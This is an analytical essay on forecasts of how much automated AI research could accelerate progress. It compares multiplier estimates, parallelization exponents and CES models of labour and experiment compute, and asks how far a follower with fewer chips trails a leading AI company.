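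*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives another estimate for full automation, using a comparison rather than a list. It compares an ordinary AI company with an imaginary one whose researchers are slower and less able. It argues that if losing so much labour would greatly slow a company, gaining a similar amount should greatly speed it up. For a company with 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researcher and runs 50 times faster, the post suggests a speed-up of about 20x, and at least roughly 10x.

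That argument holds only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, and the Slack poll gives some reason to doubt that they are. Its respondents expected to lose 40% of their speed with a tenth of the compute but to gain only 18% with ten times as much. If labour behaves the same way, a company with too few researchers could suffer badly while one with a vast surplus gained much less than 20x.

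### Beyond the best human researcher: 250x and 2,000x

Nobody has worked with an AI researcher far better than the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from a difference among human researchers. They asked the same eight people about research taste separately from engineering. The median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the best taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland used 3.25 instead of 6.25 because AIs at this level would already have more engineering skill than they could use.

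A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such gaps above the best human. Each gap is a factor of 3.25, so two gaps give a factor of about 10. Multiplying the previous milestone's 25 by 10 gives 250.

They estimated how many more steps of that size artificial superintelligence would take. Surpassing the best researcher in the whole field, instead of the best at one company, would take a little less than one step. Becoming as good at all other cognitive work would take about half a step more, because many of the skills would carry over. The total is 1.25 steps, and 10 to the power of 1.25 is about 18. They reduced the 18 to 8 because they expect returns to research to fall as AI improves. Multiplying 8 by 250 gives a multiplier of 2,000. Without the reduction, it would be about 4,400.

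Small changes to the first survey answer have large effects. If the difference in taste were 2x, the 250 would become 100. One commenter in the debate over Amdahl's law, discussed below, guesses that the best employees use compute ten times as well as the median ones, which would raise the 250 to 2,500.

The calculation also assumes that taste can keep improving well past the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the best researchers are far ahead of the merely good ones, with no sign of levelling off near the top, and that it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the level of the best living human. They think better experiment selection alone could eventually be worth a factor of 1,000 or more. Their argument makes some room above the human range likely, but gives little basis for estimating how much.

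The multiplier also becomes hard to interpret at very high values. If AI makes a discovery that humans alone would never have made, the human-only time is infinite, and so is the multiplier. The scenario shows the multiplier climbing to a million by 2035, though its creators say the story would be much the same if it levelled off at 1,000.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors, is the best-known objection to such large multipliers. If a fraction f of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can become at most 1/f times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. *AI's most important number has never been measured* gives the example of a job in which a quarter of the work stays at its original speed, which limits the overall speedup to a factor of four. A multiplier of 25 is therefore possible only if at most 4% of the original research work stays at its ordinary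 speed. For a multiplier of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, or about a minute in a 40-hour week.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law limits how fast researchers complete their tasks, but progress also depends on how much they learn from each one. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time, the law seems to cap the speed-up at 2x, but progress can triple without anyone working faster if the AI picks experiments that are each three times as valuable.

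Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, found this reply too simple because building better models also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and better experiments do not make up for every failure in these tasks. For example, a company that cannot reliably judge a model's answers to subjective questions will struggle to improve them, however fast the rest of its research goes. Newman added that good judgement about experiments is an advanced skill that AI would probably develop well after the ability to code them.

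Newman withdrew part of the objection in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, after the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others explained how broadly they interpreted the milestones. On their reading, a superhuman AI researcher has to match the best humans at any task that would otherwise hold up the work, and do it 30 times faster. No part of a human researcher's job remains at human speed. This makes the 25x multiplier easier to defend but the milestone harder to reach, so Newman shifted to doubting the forecast dates. Newman still found the largest multipliers hard to believe when chips, human experts and real-world data stay roughly fixed.

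The definition does not account for data. Lifland wrote in the same discussion that collecting data should probably be treated separately from research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to make up for much of what humans now supply. That expectation matters a lot if Epoch AI is right that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

Full automation also leaves the chips at their old speed. When one team at an AI company is writing code, another team's experiments are usually running, so the chips are rarely idle, and faster researchers cannot run many more experiments of the same size. To reach 25x, they have to learn about 25 times as much from each hour of chip time.

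The reply to Amdahl's law works only if that much improvement is possible, and the Slack poll offers some support. Researchers who could make 40% of their usual progress with a tenth of their compute would be learning four times as much per chip-hour. Extending this pattern to a thirtieth of the compute gives the 7.7x in the estimate of 26, and requires no more skill than the polled researchers already have. The rest of the estimate would have to come from more labour and better taste.

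Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One argued that many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, so an AI with better judgement could pick those. Running smaller experiments also has limits, because some techniques work only in large models, and a company that tested them only at small scale would wrongly discard them.

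The reply is weakest for the superhuman coder, because humans still choose the experiments. If coding became 100 times faster and nothing else changed, research would go 5 times faster only if coding takes up about 81% of research time today. The 5x multiplier therefore depends on coders finding large savings in compute. One interviewee said that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments, and another pointed out that companies remove most bugs in small trial runs before starting the large ones.

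For the superhuman AI researcher, the reply justifies a multiplier well above what the time spent on each task would suggest. A multiplier between 10 and 30 is consistent with both the staged estimate and the interviews, though neither rules out values outside that range. The 250x and 2,000x multipliers require AI to have much better research taste than any human. Lifland told AXRP that the rate at which AI's research taste improves is the most important number for a fast takeoff, and that essentially no public research has studied it.

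## Turning more researcher copies into research output

A follower with half the leader's chips can run half as many copies of the same AI researcher. Under the assumptions already used to estimate the leader's multiplier, those copies would do more than half as much research, because each added copy contributes less than the one before. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, expect 30 times as many researchers to make research only 3 times as fast.

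### Why extra copies add less

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many of the same goods. Doubling the number of researchers may not double research output, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

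Some steps also have to wait for others. A training run is a long chain of computations in which each depends on earlier ones, and a researcher often needs the result of one experiment to choose the next. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because finding, installing and testing improvements takes several rounds. Coordination also gets harder as researchers are added, since a million of them need plans that don't overlap, and each has to learn what the others have found.

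Copies of one model also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than it did with Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland count this loss separately, as a factor of about 0.5 for less diversity, so the 3x for extra researchers doesn't include it. If the leader and follower run the same model, the loss is roughly the same for both and cancels out when comparing them.

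AI copies also have advantages over human teams. They start with the same knowledge, need no training period, and can share code and experiment logs instantly. Developers may eventually make copies think more differently from one another than human colleagues do. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time improvement in how well researchers work in parallel. Exponents based on human research might therefore underestimate what additional AI copies contribute to research output.

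### The formula and its origin

Forecasters usually put all of this into one number, the parallelization exponent λ:

combined output of N copies ∝ N^λ

A thousand copies do 1,000 times the work of one copy if λ = 1, about 32 times if λ = 0.5, and about 9 times if λ = 0.32.

The formula comes from the growth models of the economist Charles Jones. In a 1995 model, Jones made the pace of technological progress depend on the number of researchers, raised to a power, and on how much they had already discovered. Later work on AI has kept this structure. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) builds on it to describe an economy that automates research, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) applies it to AI software:

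growth rate of software = a × (research input)^λ ÷ S^β

Here S is the level of software, a is a constant, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Economists call the effect behind λ "stepping on toes".

Both λ and β slow research down, but only λ determines what a follower loses by having fewer researchers at a given moment. The two are hard to tell apart in historical data because, in the long run, technology in this model grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses growth rates of 4% a year for research effort and 1.25% for productivity in the whole economy, which gives a ratio of about 0.31. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6 both fit these figures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 in one of the estimates the paper draws on.

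### The exponent behind AI 2027's estimate

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't state an exponent, but their guess implies one. If 30 times as many researchers make research 3 times faster, then 30^λ = 3, so

λ = ln 3 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.32

Their range of 1.5x to 6x gives exponents from 0.12 to 0.53.

This 0.32 differs slightly from the λ in most models because it measures how much extra copies speed up the whole research process, which is less than how much they add to research labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a fixed supply of chips for experiments limits progress, so their 3x already accounts for some of the time spent waiting for experiments.

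Forethought separates the two effects, setting λ at 0.6 for the diminishing returns to parallel work and giving labour a weight α of 0.5 in software progress, with experiment compute making up the other half. Multiplying λ by α gives an exponent of 0.3 for research speed, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. Thirty times as many copies then make research 30^0.3 = 2.8 times faster, close to AI 2027's 3x. (The paper prints the exponent as α^λ, but only the product αλ gives 2.8.) Most of the apparent disagreement between 0.32 and 0.6 therefore comes from defining the exponent differently.

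### What the other estimates rest on

Tom Davidson's 2023 model uses an exponent of 0.7. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* lowers it to 0.1, which penalizes parallel research much more heavily. With the model's best-guess settings, this change delays full automation from 2040 to about 2045. With more aggressive settings, the delay is two years.

The AI Futures Model uses an exponent of about 0.5 on the number of coders, so quadrupling them only roughly doubles their combined output. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of the model's parameter values are grounded in data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

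| Source | Exponent | What it applies to | What remains with half the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 0.32 (0.12–0.53) | Research speed, with experiment chips fixed | 80% (69–92%) |
| Forethought, after weighting labour | 0.3 (0.15–0.6) | Research speed, with experiment chips fixed | 81% (66–90%) |
| AI Futures Model | About 0.5 | Coding labour | 71% |
| Forethought, before weighting labour | 0.6 | Research labour | 66% |
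| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.7 | Research input | 62% |

None of these exponents comes from an experiment with AI researchers. Forethought says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for its value, and refers readers to a discussion on the website for Davidson's model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also saw no justification for the estimate, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The agreement between 2.8x and 3x therefore suggests little more than that the two groups have similar intuitions. Forethought's paper also draws on AI 2027's estimates, so the groups didn't work in isolation.

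Epoch AI has better data, but it estimates r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports Epoch's estimates, including 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. In the growth model, r is labour's exponent divided by β, so these estimates, like the figures for the whole economy, don't determine the exponent on their own. Forethought's median r of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of 0.3 and a β of 0.25. An exponent of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 would give the same r, but a follower with half the copies would then lose 34% of its research speed instead of 19%.

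Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, offers no value for λ and says that hardly anyone has studied how well AI research can be done in parallel. One experiment he proposes would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Fixing the period would make the result depend less on ideas getting harder to find. The researchers could look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and test whether better coordination tools change it.

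### Penalising labour or all research input

Forethought's paper applies λ to labour and experiment compute together in its main model, but to labour only in its estimate of the initial speed-up from automation. The two versions give the same result when only the number of copies changes, but different results for a follower that is short of chips for experiments as well as for running copies.

With Forethought's λ of 0.6 and equal weights for labour and experiment compute, a follower with half the leader's labour and experiment compute works at 0.5^0.6, or 66%, of the leader's speed if λ applies to all research input. If λ applies only to labour, having half the copies reduces the follower's speed to 81% of the leader's, and having half the experiment compute reduces that by a further 29%, to 57%.

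Trammell's comparison with manufacturing supports the first version, since two teams that duplicate each other's work waste chips as well as labour. Running more experiments in parallel also doesn't shorten any one of them. But if a project plans its experiments well enough to avoid overlap, the penalty may need to be smaller than the one for labour.

Other models fall somewhere in between. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives both labour and compute diminishing returns. The AI Futures Model does too, but its labour exponent covers only coding. Research taste is a separate term, averaged over the project's researchers, so adding a thousand copies with the same judgement doesn't raise it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier estimate gives large workforces a greater effect, because it assumes that extra researchers improve the choice of experiments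 by thinking longer about each one. A forecaster who takes λ from one of these models has to apply it to the same kind of work that it covers in that model.

### What half the copies costs the follower

With an exponent of 0.32, a follower that runs 125,000 copies to OpenBrain's 250,000 gets about 80% (0.5^0.32) as much from its labour as OpenBrain does, compared with 50% if the exponent were 1.

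A harsh penalty on parallel work therefore reduces both the follower's disadvantage and the value of the leader's extra chips. If OpenBrain used the pooled American chips in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* to run 2.5 times as many copies, labour's contribution would rise by 34% at an exponent of 0.32, compared with 150% without any penalty.

The same exponent affects the leader's multiplier, so a forecaster can't choose different values for the leader and the follower. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's staged estimate of 26x for the superhuman AI researcher, replacing the 3x for extra researchers with 1.5x would reduce the multiplier to 13x. A follower with equally good AI, half the copies and enough chips for experiments would then reach 12x. Replacing the 3x with 6x would raise the leader's multiplier to 52x but the follower's only to 36x. Assumptions that make the leader very fast because of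 its huge workforce also leave the follower further behind.

The loss could be smaller than 20% if λ falls as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might first take on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, leaving harder ones to later copies. The exponent of 0.32 is an average over the whole increase from the human staff to 30 times as many researchers. But the follower lacks only the last copies in that increase, which add the least. If the exponent there were 0.12, the follower would lose only 8%.

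Trammell goes further and argues that a constant exponent is implausible for very large workforces, because with any λ above zero, a project could reach any speed by adding enough researchers. In Trammell's alternative, research is limited by whichever is scarcer: the number of researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing up and recombining their work, such as software that lets AI agents work on the same project. If OpenBrain's tools could make good use of only 100,000 copies, a follower with the same tools and 125,000 copies would do research as fast as OpenBrain.

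Such a limit would give the leader a reason to improve its coordination tools before running more copies. A follower with worse tools could then do research more slowly than the leader, even with the same number of chips. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that automation could change this by rapidly increasing their number.

### More copies or faster copies

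A project can partly choose how many copies of its AI to run. *AI 2027* equates OpenBrain's 200,000 copies with 50,000 top humans working at 30 times human speed. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, these copies would use 5% of OpenBrain's compute, and each would produce about 400 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) a second. One AI agent may use several copies, for instance to try a task several times and keep the best result, and the average here is four copies per agent. Multiplying 200,000 by 30 would therefore overstate the workforce by a factor of four.

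Dean gives somewhat different figures for the leading company, which uses 6% of its compute for this purpose throughout 2027. It runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second in the last. The forecast's summary gives about a million copies at the end of the year. Part of the increase comes from more chips, and most of the rest comes from better software, which lets the company replace a model with 10 trillion parameters (learned weights) with a more capable one that has 2 trillion.

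*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such efficiency gains to population growth, because they let a project run more researcher copies on the same chips. A trailing project without these gains has a smaller share of the copies than of the compute.

A project can also run fewer copies at higher speed on the same chips. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model from memory, and doing this for many copies at once saves a lot of work. Serving fewer copies at a time makes each one faster but loses some of that saving. Dean calculates the extremes of this trade-off for 1,000 of the specialised chips that the leader is expected to have in 2027, which together have the processing power of 100,000 H100s.

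| Use of the same 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as possible | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Dean's forecast for early 2027, scaled to 1,000 chips | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| Very fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making researchers faster speeds up research more than increasing their number by the same factor, because faster researchers also finish sequential steps sooner. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's staged estimate, making everyone 30 times faster speeds up research 7.7 times (after correcting their slip), while having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up 3 times. Forethought's corresponding figures are 5.5 and 2.8, for a combined speed-up of 15. Forethought's main equation has no separate term for speed. If all of the 900-fold (30 × 30) increase in labour came from extra copies,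 the speed-up would be only 7.7.

But running copies very fast leaves too few of them. If the gains from speed and from the number of copies in AI 2027 both follow power laws, the very fast setup produces about 1.1 times as much research as the setup with the most copies, and the middle setup produces 1.5 times as much. The middle setup does best because its copies are five times faster than the slowest ones and it loses only an eighth of the total tokens. This calculation extrapolates the power laws well beyond a factor of 30, but it supports Dean's guess that the company would choose something between the extremes.

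A follower with half the chips should therefore cut the number of copies before it cuts their speed. By AI 2027's figures, it would have 80% of the leader's research speed if it ran half as many copies at full speed, but 66% if it ran as many copies as the leader at half the speed. This assumes that its chips can run the model as fast as the leader's can. If weaker memory limits it to a quarter as many copies at the leader's speed, it keeps 64%.

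A follower may be unable to run copies as fast as the leader's fastest. Kokotajlo and Lifland think OpenBrain might have a small number of specialised chips, such as those from the American company Cerebras, that could run some copies at up to 2,000 tokens a second, five times the speed of its other copies. On the same figures, a follower without such chips would need about 20 times as many ordinary copies to match the fast ones.

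## Combining research labour with experiment compute

A follower with half as many AI copies as the leader keeps about 80% of the leader's research speed only if it can run as many experiments. Usually it has fewer chips for experiments too. To combine the two losses, forecasters need a formula for how research labour and experiment compute together produce progress, including how well more of one makes up for less of the other.

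### The CES production function

Most of them borrow the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function from economics, where it usually describes how workers and machines produce goods. For AI research it becomes

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, L is research labour (human researchers plus AI copies, adjusted for how much each gets done) and E is experiment compute. All three equal 1 at the starting point, an AI company with only its human staff. At that point, 1% more labour raises speed by α%, where the weight α is between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

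The formula behaves in three different ways, depending on ρ:

- If ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), labour and experiments are substitutes. Enough researchers can replace missing experiments, and speed keeps rising as a company adds labour.
- If ρ is 0 (σ = 1), the formula reduces to the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = L^α × E^(1−α). Speed still has no upper limit, but with α = 0.5 each doubling of labour adds only 41%.
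- If ρ is below 0 (σ below 1), they are complements, and the scarcer one increasingly sets the pace. In the extreme case, where σ is 0, extra labour without extra experiments adds nothing.

When ρ is negative, research on a fixed number of chips has a maximum speed, however much labour is added. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the experiment term remains, so the maximum is (1 − α)^(1/ρ) times E. With equal weights and E = 1, the maximum is 2^5, or 32, times the starting speed when ρ is −0.2, and 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times when ρ is −0.4.

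| ρ | σ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Cap, equal weights | Cap if experiments have a weight of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30x | none | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17x | 1,024x | 58x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10x | 32x | 7.6x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8x | 5.7x | 2.8x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2x | 2x | 1.5x |

The 900 stands for 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast. The weights matter as much to the cap as ρ does, though people mostly argue about ρ. Raising the weight of experiments from a half to two-thirds cuts the cap at ρ = −0.2 from 32x to less than 8x.

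With equal weights, labour alone can produce *AI 2027*'s multiplier of 25 only if ρ is above about −0.22. The threshold is −0.13 for a multiplier of 250 and −0.09 for 2,000. These thresholds assume that better research taste counts as labour. If taste makes each experiment more informative, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argue, it works more like extra experiments and raises the cap on the multiplier.

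### Why the elasticity cancels for a rival

Suppose a follower has the leader's AI and s times its chips, and divides them between copies and experiments in the same proportions. It then has s times the labour and s times the experiment compute, and s comes out of the brackets:

[α(sL)^ρ + (1 − α)(sE)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = s × [αL^ρ + (1 − α)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

So the follower's relative speed k equals s, whatever ρ and α are. Economists call this property constant returns to scale. With 900 times the labour, the leader goes 30, 10 or 4.8 times as fast as its human staff would, depending on whether ρ is 0, −0.2 or −0.4. A follower with half the chips goes 15, 5 or 2.4 times as fast as that same staff, so the ratio between the two projects' speeds is 0.5 in each case.

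This helps a forecaster, because researchers disagree widely about the elasticity. Two recent models even make opposite assumptions about which use of compute drives progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts only the compute that runs automated researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only explosion. Under either assumption, if returns are constant, a follower with half the leader's chips does research at half the leader's speed.

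The result depends on three conditions: returns to scale are constant, all research labour comes from chips, and both projects have equally good AI. The table shows what happens to a follower with s = 0.5 when one of these conditions fails. It assumes equal weights and, in the rows with AI labour, a leader with 100 times the labour of its human staff.

| Follower's situation | k at ρ = 0 | k at ρ = −0.2 | k at ρ = −0.4 |
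|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ of 0.6 on all research input | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| λ of 0.6 on labour only | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equal human staffs, no AI labour | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Each AI copy does a fifth as much work as the leader's | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

A parallelization exponent λ below 1 reduces the follower's loss. If λ applies to all research input, k becomes s^λ and the elasticity still cancels. If λ applies only to labour, k also depends on ρ and moves closer to 0.50 as experiments limit progress more.

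The number of AI copies a company can run depends on its chips, but the number of human researchers it employs doesn't. Before automation, a follower with as many good researchers as the leader and half the experiment compute works at about 70% of the leader's speed. Once AI copies do nearly all the work, its relative speed falls to 50%. Automation alone can therefore reduce a well-staffed follower's relative speed by more than a quarter, even if its AI is as good as the leader's and neither company's chip stock changes.

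AI quality makes the largest difference in the table, and a low elasticity helps a follower with weaker AI. If experiments limit both projects, the leader gains little from its better researchers. A follower whose copies do a fifth as much work has 37% of the leader's speed at ρ = −0.4, compared with 22% in the Cobb–Douglas case. A forecaster who expects compute to be a severe bottleneck should expect both a smaller multiplier for the leader and a smaller penalty for a rival with weaker AI.

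### The compute exponent in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't use a CES function, but their estimate for the superhuman AI researcher contains an exponent for experiment compute. They assume that researchers at a leading company who lost nine-tenths of their compute would keep 40% of their speed. If speed follows a power of compute, then 0.1^x = 0.4, and

x = ln 0.4 ÷ ln 0.1 ≈ 0.40

With this exponent, halving experiment compute while labour stays the same leaves 76% of the speed (0.5^0.40). (Their uncorrected 22% for a thirtieth of the compute would imply about 0.45.)

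The exponent of 0.40 is mostly judgement, since Kokotajlo and Lifland got it by lowering the Slack poll's median of 60%. The unadjusted median gives an exponent of 0.22, and the individual answers give anything from 0 to 0.70. The polls about having ten times more compute also give exponents below 0.40. The Twitter result is between 0.08 and 0.30, probably nearer 0.30, and the Slack result is 0.07.

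AI companies' spending suggests a higher exponent on compute. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar spent on researchers should buy as much progress as the last dollar spent on compute. With constant returns, each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share of research spending at 59% to 75% and uses the average, 0.67.

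| Source of the exponent | Compute exponent | Speed left with half the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Slack poll, ten times more compute | 0.07 | 95% |
| Twitter poll, ten times more compute | 0.08–0.30 | 81–95% |
| Slack poll, a tenth of the compute | 0.22 | 86% |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, after adjustment | 0.40 | 76% |
| Equal weights, before any λ | 0.50 | 71% |
| Ho and Whitfill, from spending, before any λ | 0.67 | 63% |

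The gap between 0.40 and 0.67 may be smaller than it looks. Applying a λ of 0.6 to all research input reduces Ho and Whitfill's 0.67 to 0.40. The match could easily be a coincidence, since neither number is based on much data.

For a follower that has lost chips, the questions about losing compute are more relevant than those about gaining it. But all of these figures describe companies with human researchers. If labour and experiments are complements, the exponent on compute rises as AI labour becomes plentiful, because experiments become the scarce input. Starting from 0.40, a hundredfold increase in labour raises the exponent to 0.63 at ρ = −0.2 and to 0.81 at ρ = −0.4.

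The polls show a larger effect from losing compute than from gaining it, which is a sign that research labour and experiment compute are complements. A CES function that fits both Slack medians has a ρ of about −0.57, but experiments have a weight of only 0.12, so the cap on speed is still about 38x. If we instead use the adjusted 40% of the speed for a tenth of the compute, and 1.6 times the speed for ten times the compute (the middle of the Twitter range), ρ is −0.42, the weight is 0.29 and the cap is about 20x. Fitting a curve to a few informal answers proves very little, but it does show that inputs can be strong complements without the cap being as low as 5.7x. It also shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland's own poll data are hard to reconcile with a multiplier of 250 unless AI learns much more from each experiment.

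### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that experiments will limit automated research. Of the software fields Epoch has studied, it notes, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three to four times a year. It also notes that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and later with language models, without dramatically accelerating science. It has no direct estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it uses a value of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, it says, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before making software ten times more efficient.

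An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of −0.43 and, with equal weights, a cap of 5x. Epoch AI acknowledges that all this evidence is weak. The growth rates are consistent with experiments mattering, but they don't show whether labour could replace experiments. The point about automation is also dated, since companies now report sizeable gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about 4 times at Anthropic, but says the sizes are hard to interpret.

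Tom Davidson rejects the comparison with manufacturing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He puts economists' estimates of ρ at −1.2 to −0.15. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers would be smarter and faster as well. Most of them cover periods too short for firms to reorganise. Over decades, firms find ways to use whatever is plentiful, and ρ looks closer to 0. Fast AI researchers might adjust in days or weeks.

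Davidson also infers ρ from the cap it implies. AI researchers with unlimited time could shrink experiments, stop bad ones early, optimise every piece of code and look for approaches that need few experiments. A washing machine factory has few equivalent options. Davidson therefore finds a cap below 10x implausible and one below 30x fairly implausible, which leaves a ρ between −0.2 and 0. This argument rests on an intuition about the cap, so it can't resolve a disagreement with someone who finds 5x believable.

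According to Davidson, the choice of ρ within that range matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But the formula already gives a threefold difference with 1,000 times the labour, when research goes 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. That is early enough to affect the leader's multiplier at the superhuman AI researcher milestone.

#### Whether experiments must grow with the models

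Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI copies and test twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, so compute limits its research less. A follower whose software is half as efficient as the leader's can run fewer copies and experiments, as if it had half as many chips.

Sceptics answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs tell researchers what will work in the next model. They say better algorithms don't let a company run more of these experiments, because it uses the improvement to train a more capable model. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

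*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) weakens this reply. It attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Compute budgets for notable models rose about fourfold a year, so much of the apparently steady progress may have come from growing returns to earlier ideas rather than from new ones. If so, that progress is weak evidence about whether researchers can do without large experiments.

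How much a smaller chip stock slows a follower depends on which side of the same dispute is right. A follower with half the leader's chips can run as many near-frontier experiments as the leader if it trains models half as large, but what it learns applies to smaller models and may be worth less. It can run only half as many if it wants to match the size of the leader's models.

#### Estimates from company data

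Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. Whitfill and Wu collected data on headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI (2016–2024), Google DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024), giving 27 company-year observations. They then estimated the percentage by which research compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, which in a CES model equals σ.

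Their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes the two strong substitutes. They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for (research compute divided by training compute), and the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ so much because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

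| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Google DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these alternative results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate implies complements rather than substitutes, though it is not statistically significantly different from the threshold of 1. So even the more optimistic version depends on how one measures the price of compute.

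The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Using the ratio also puts training compute on both sides of their second equation, which probably explains much of its 98% fit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The definitions differ, but this estimate implies a ratio of nine to one, compared with one to three in the press report.

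#### The state of the dispute in 2026

More recent work has not settled the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Davidson and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, describes the evidence on compute as mixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

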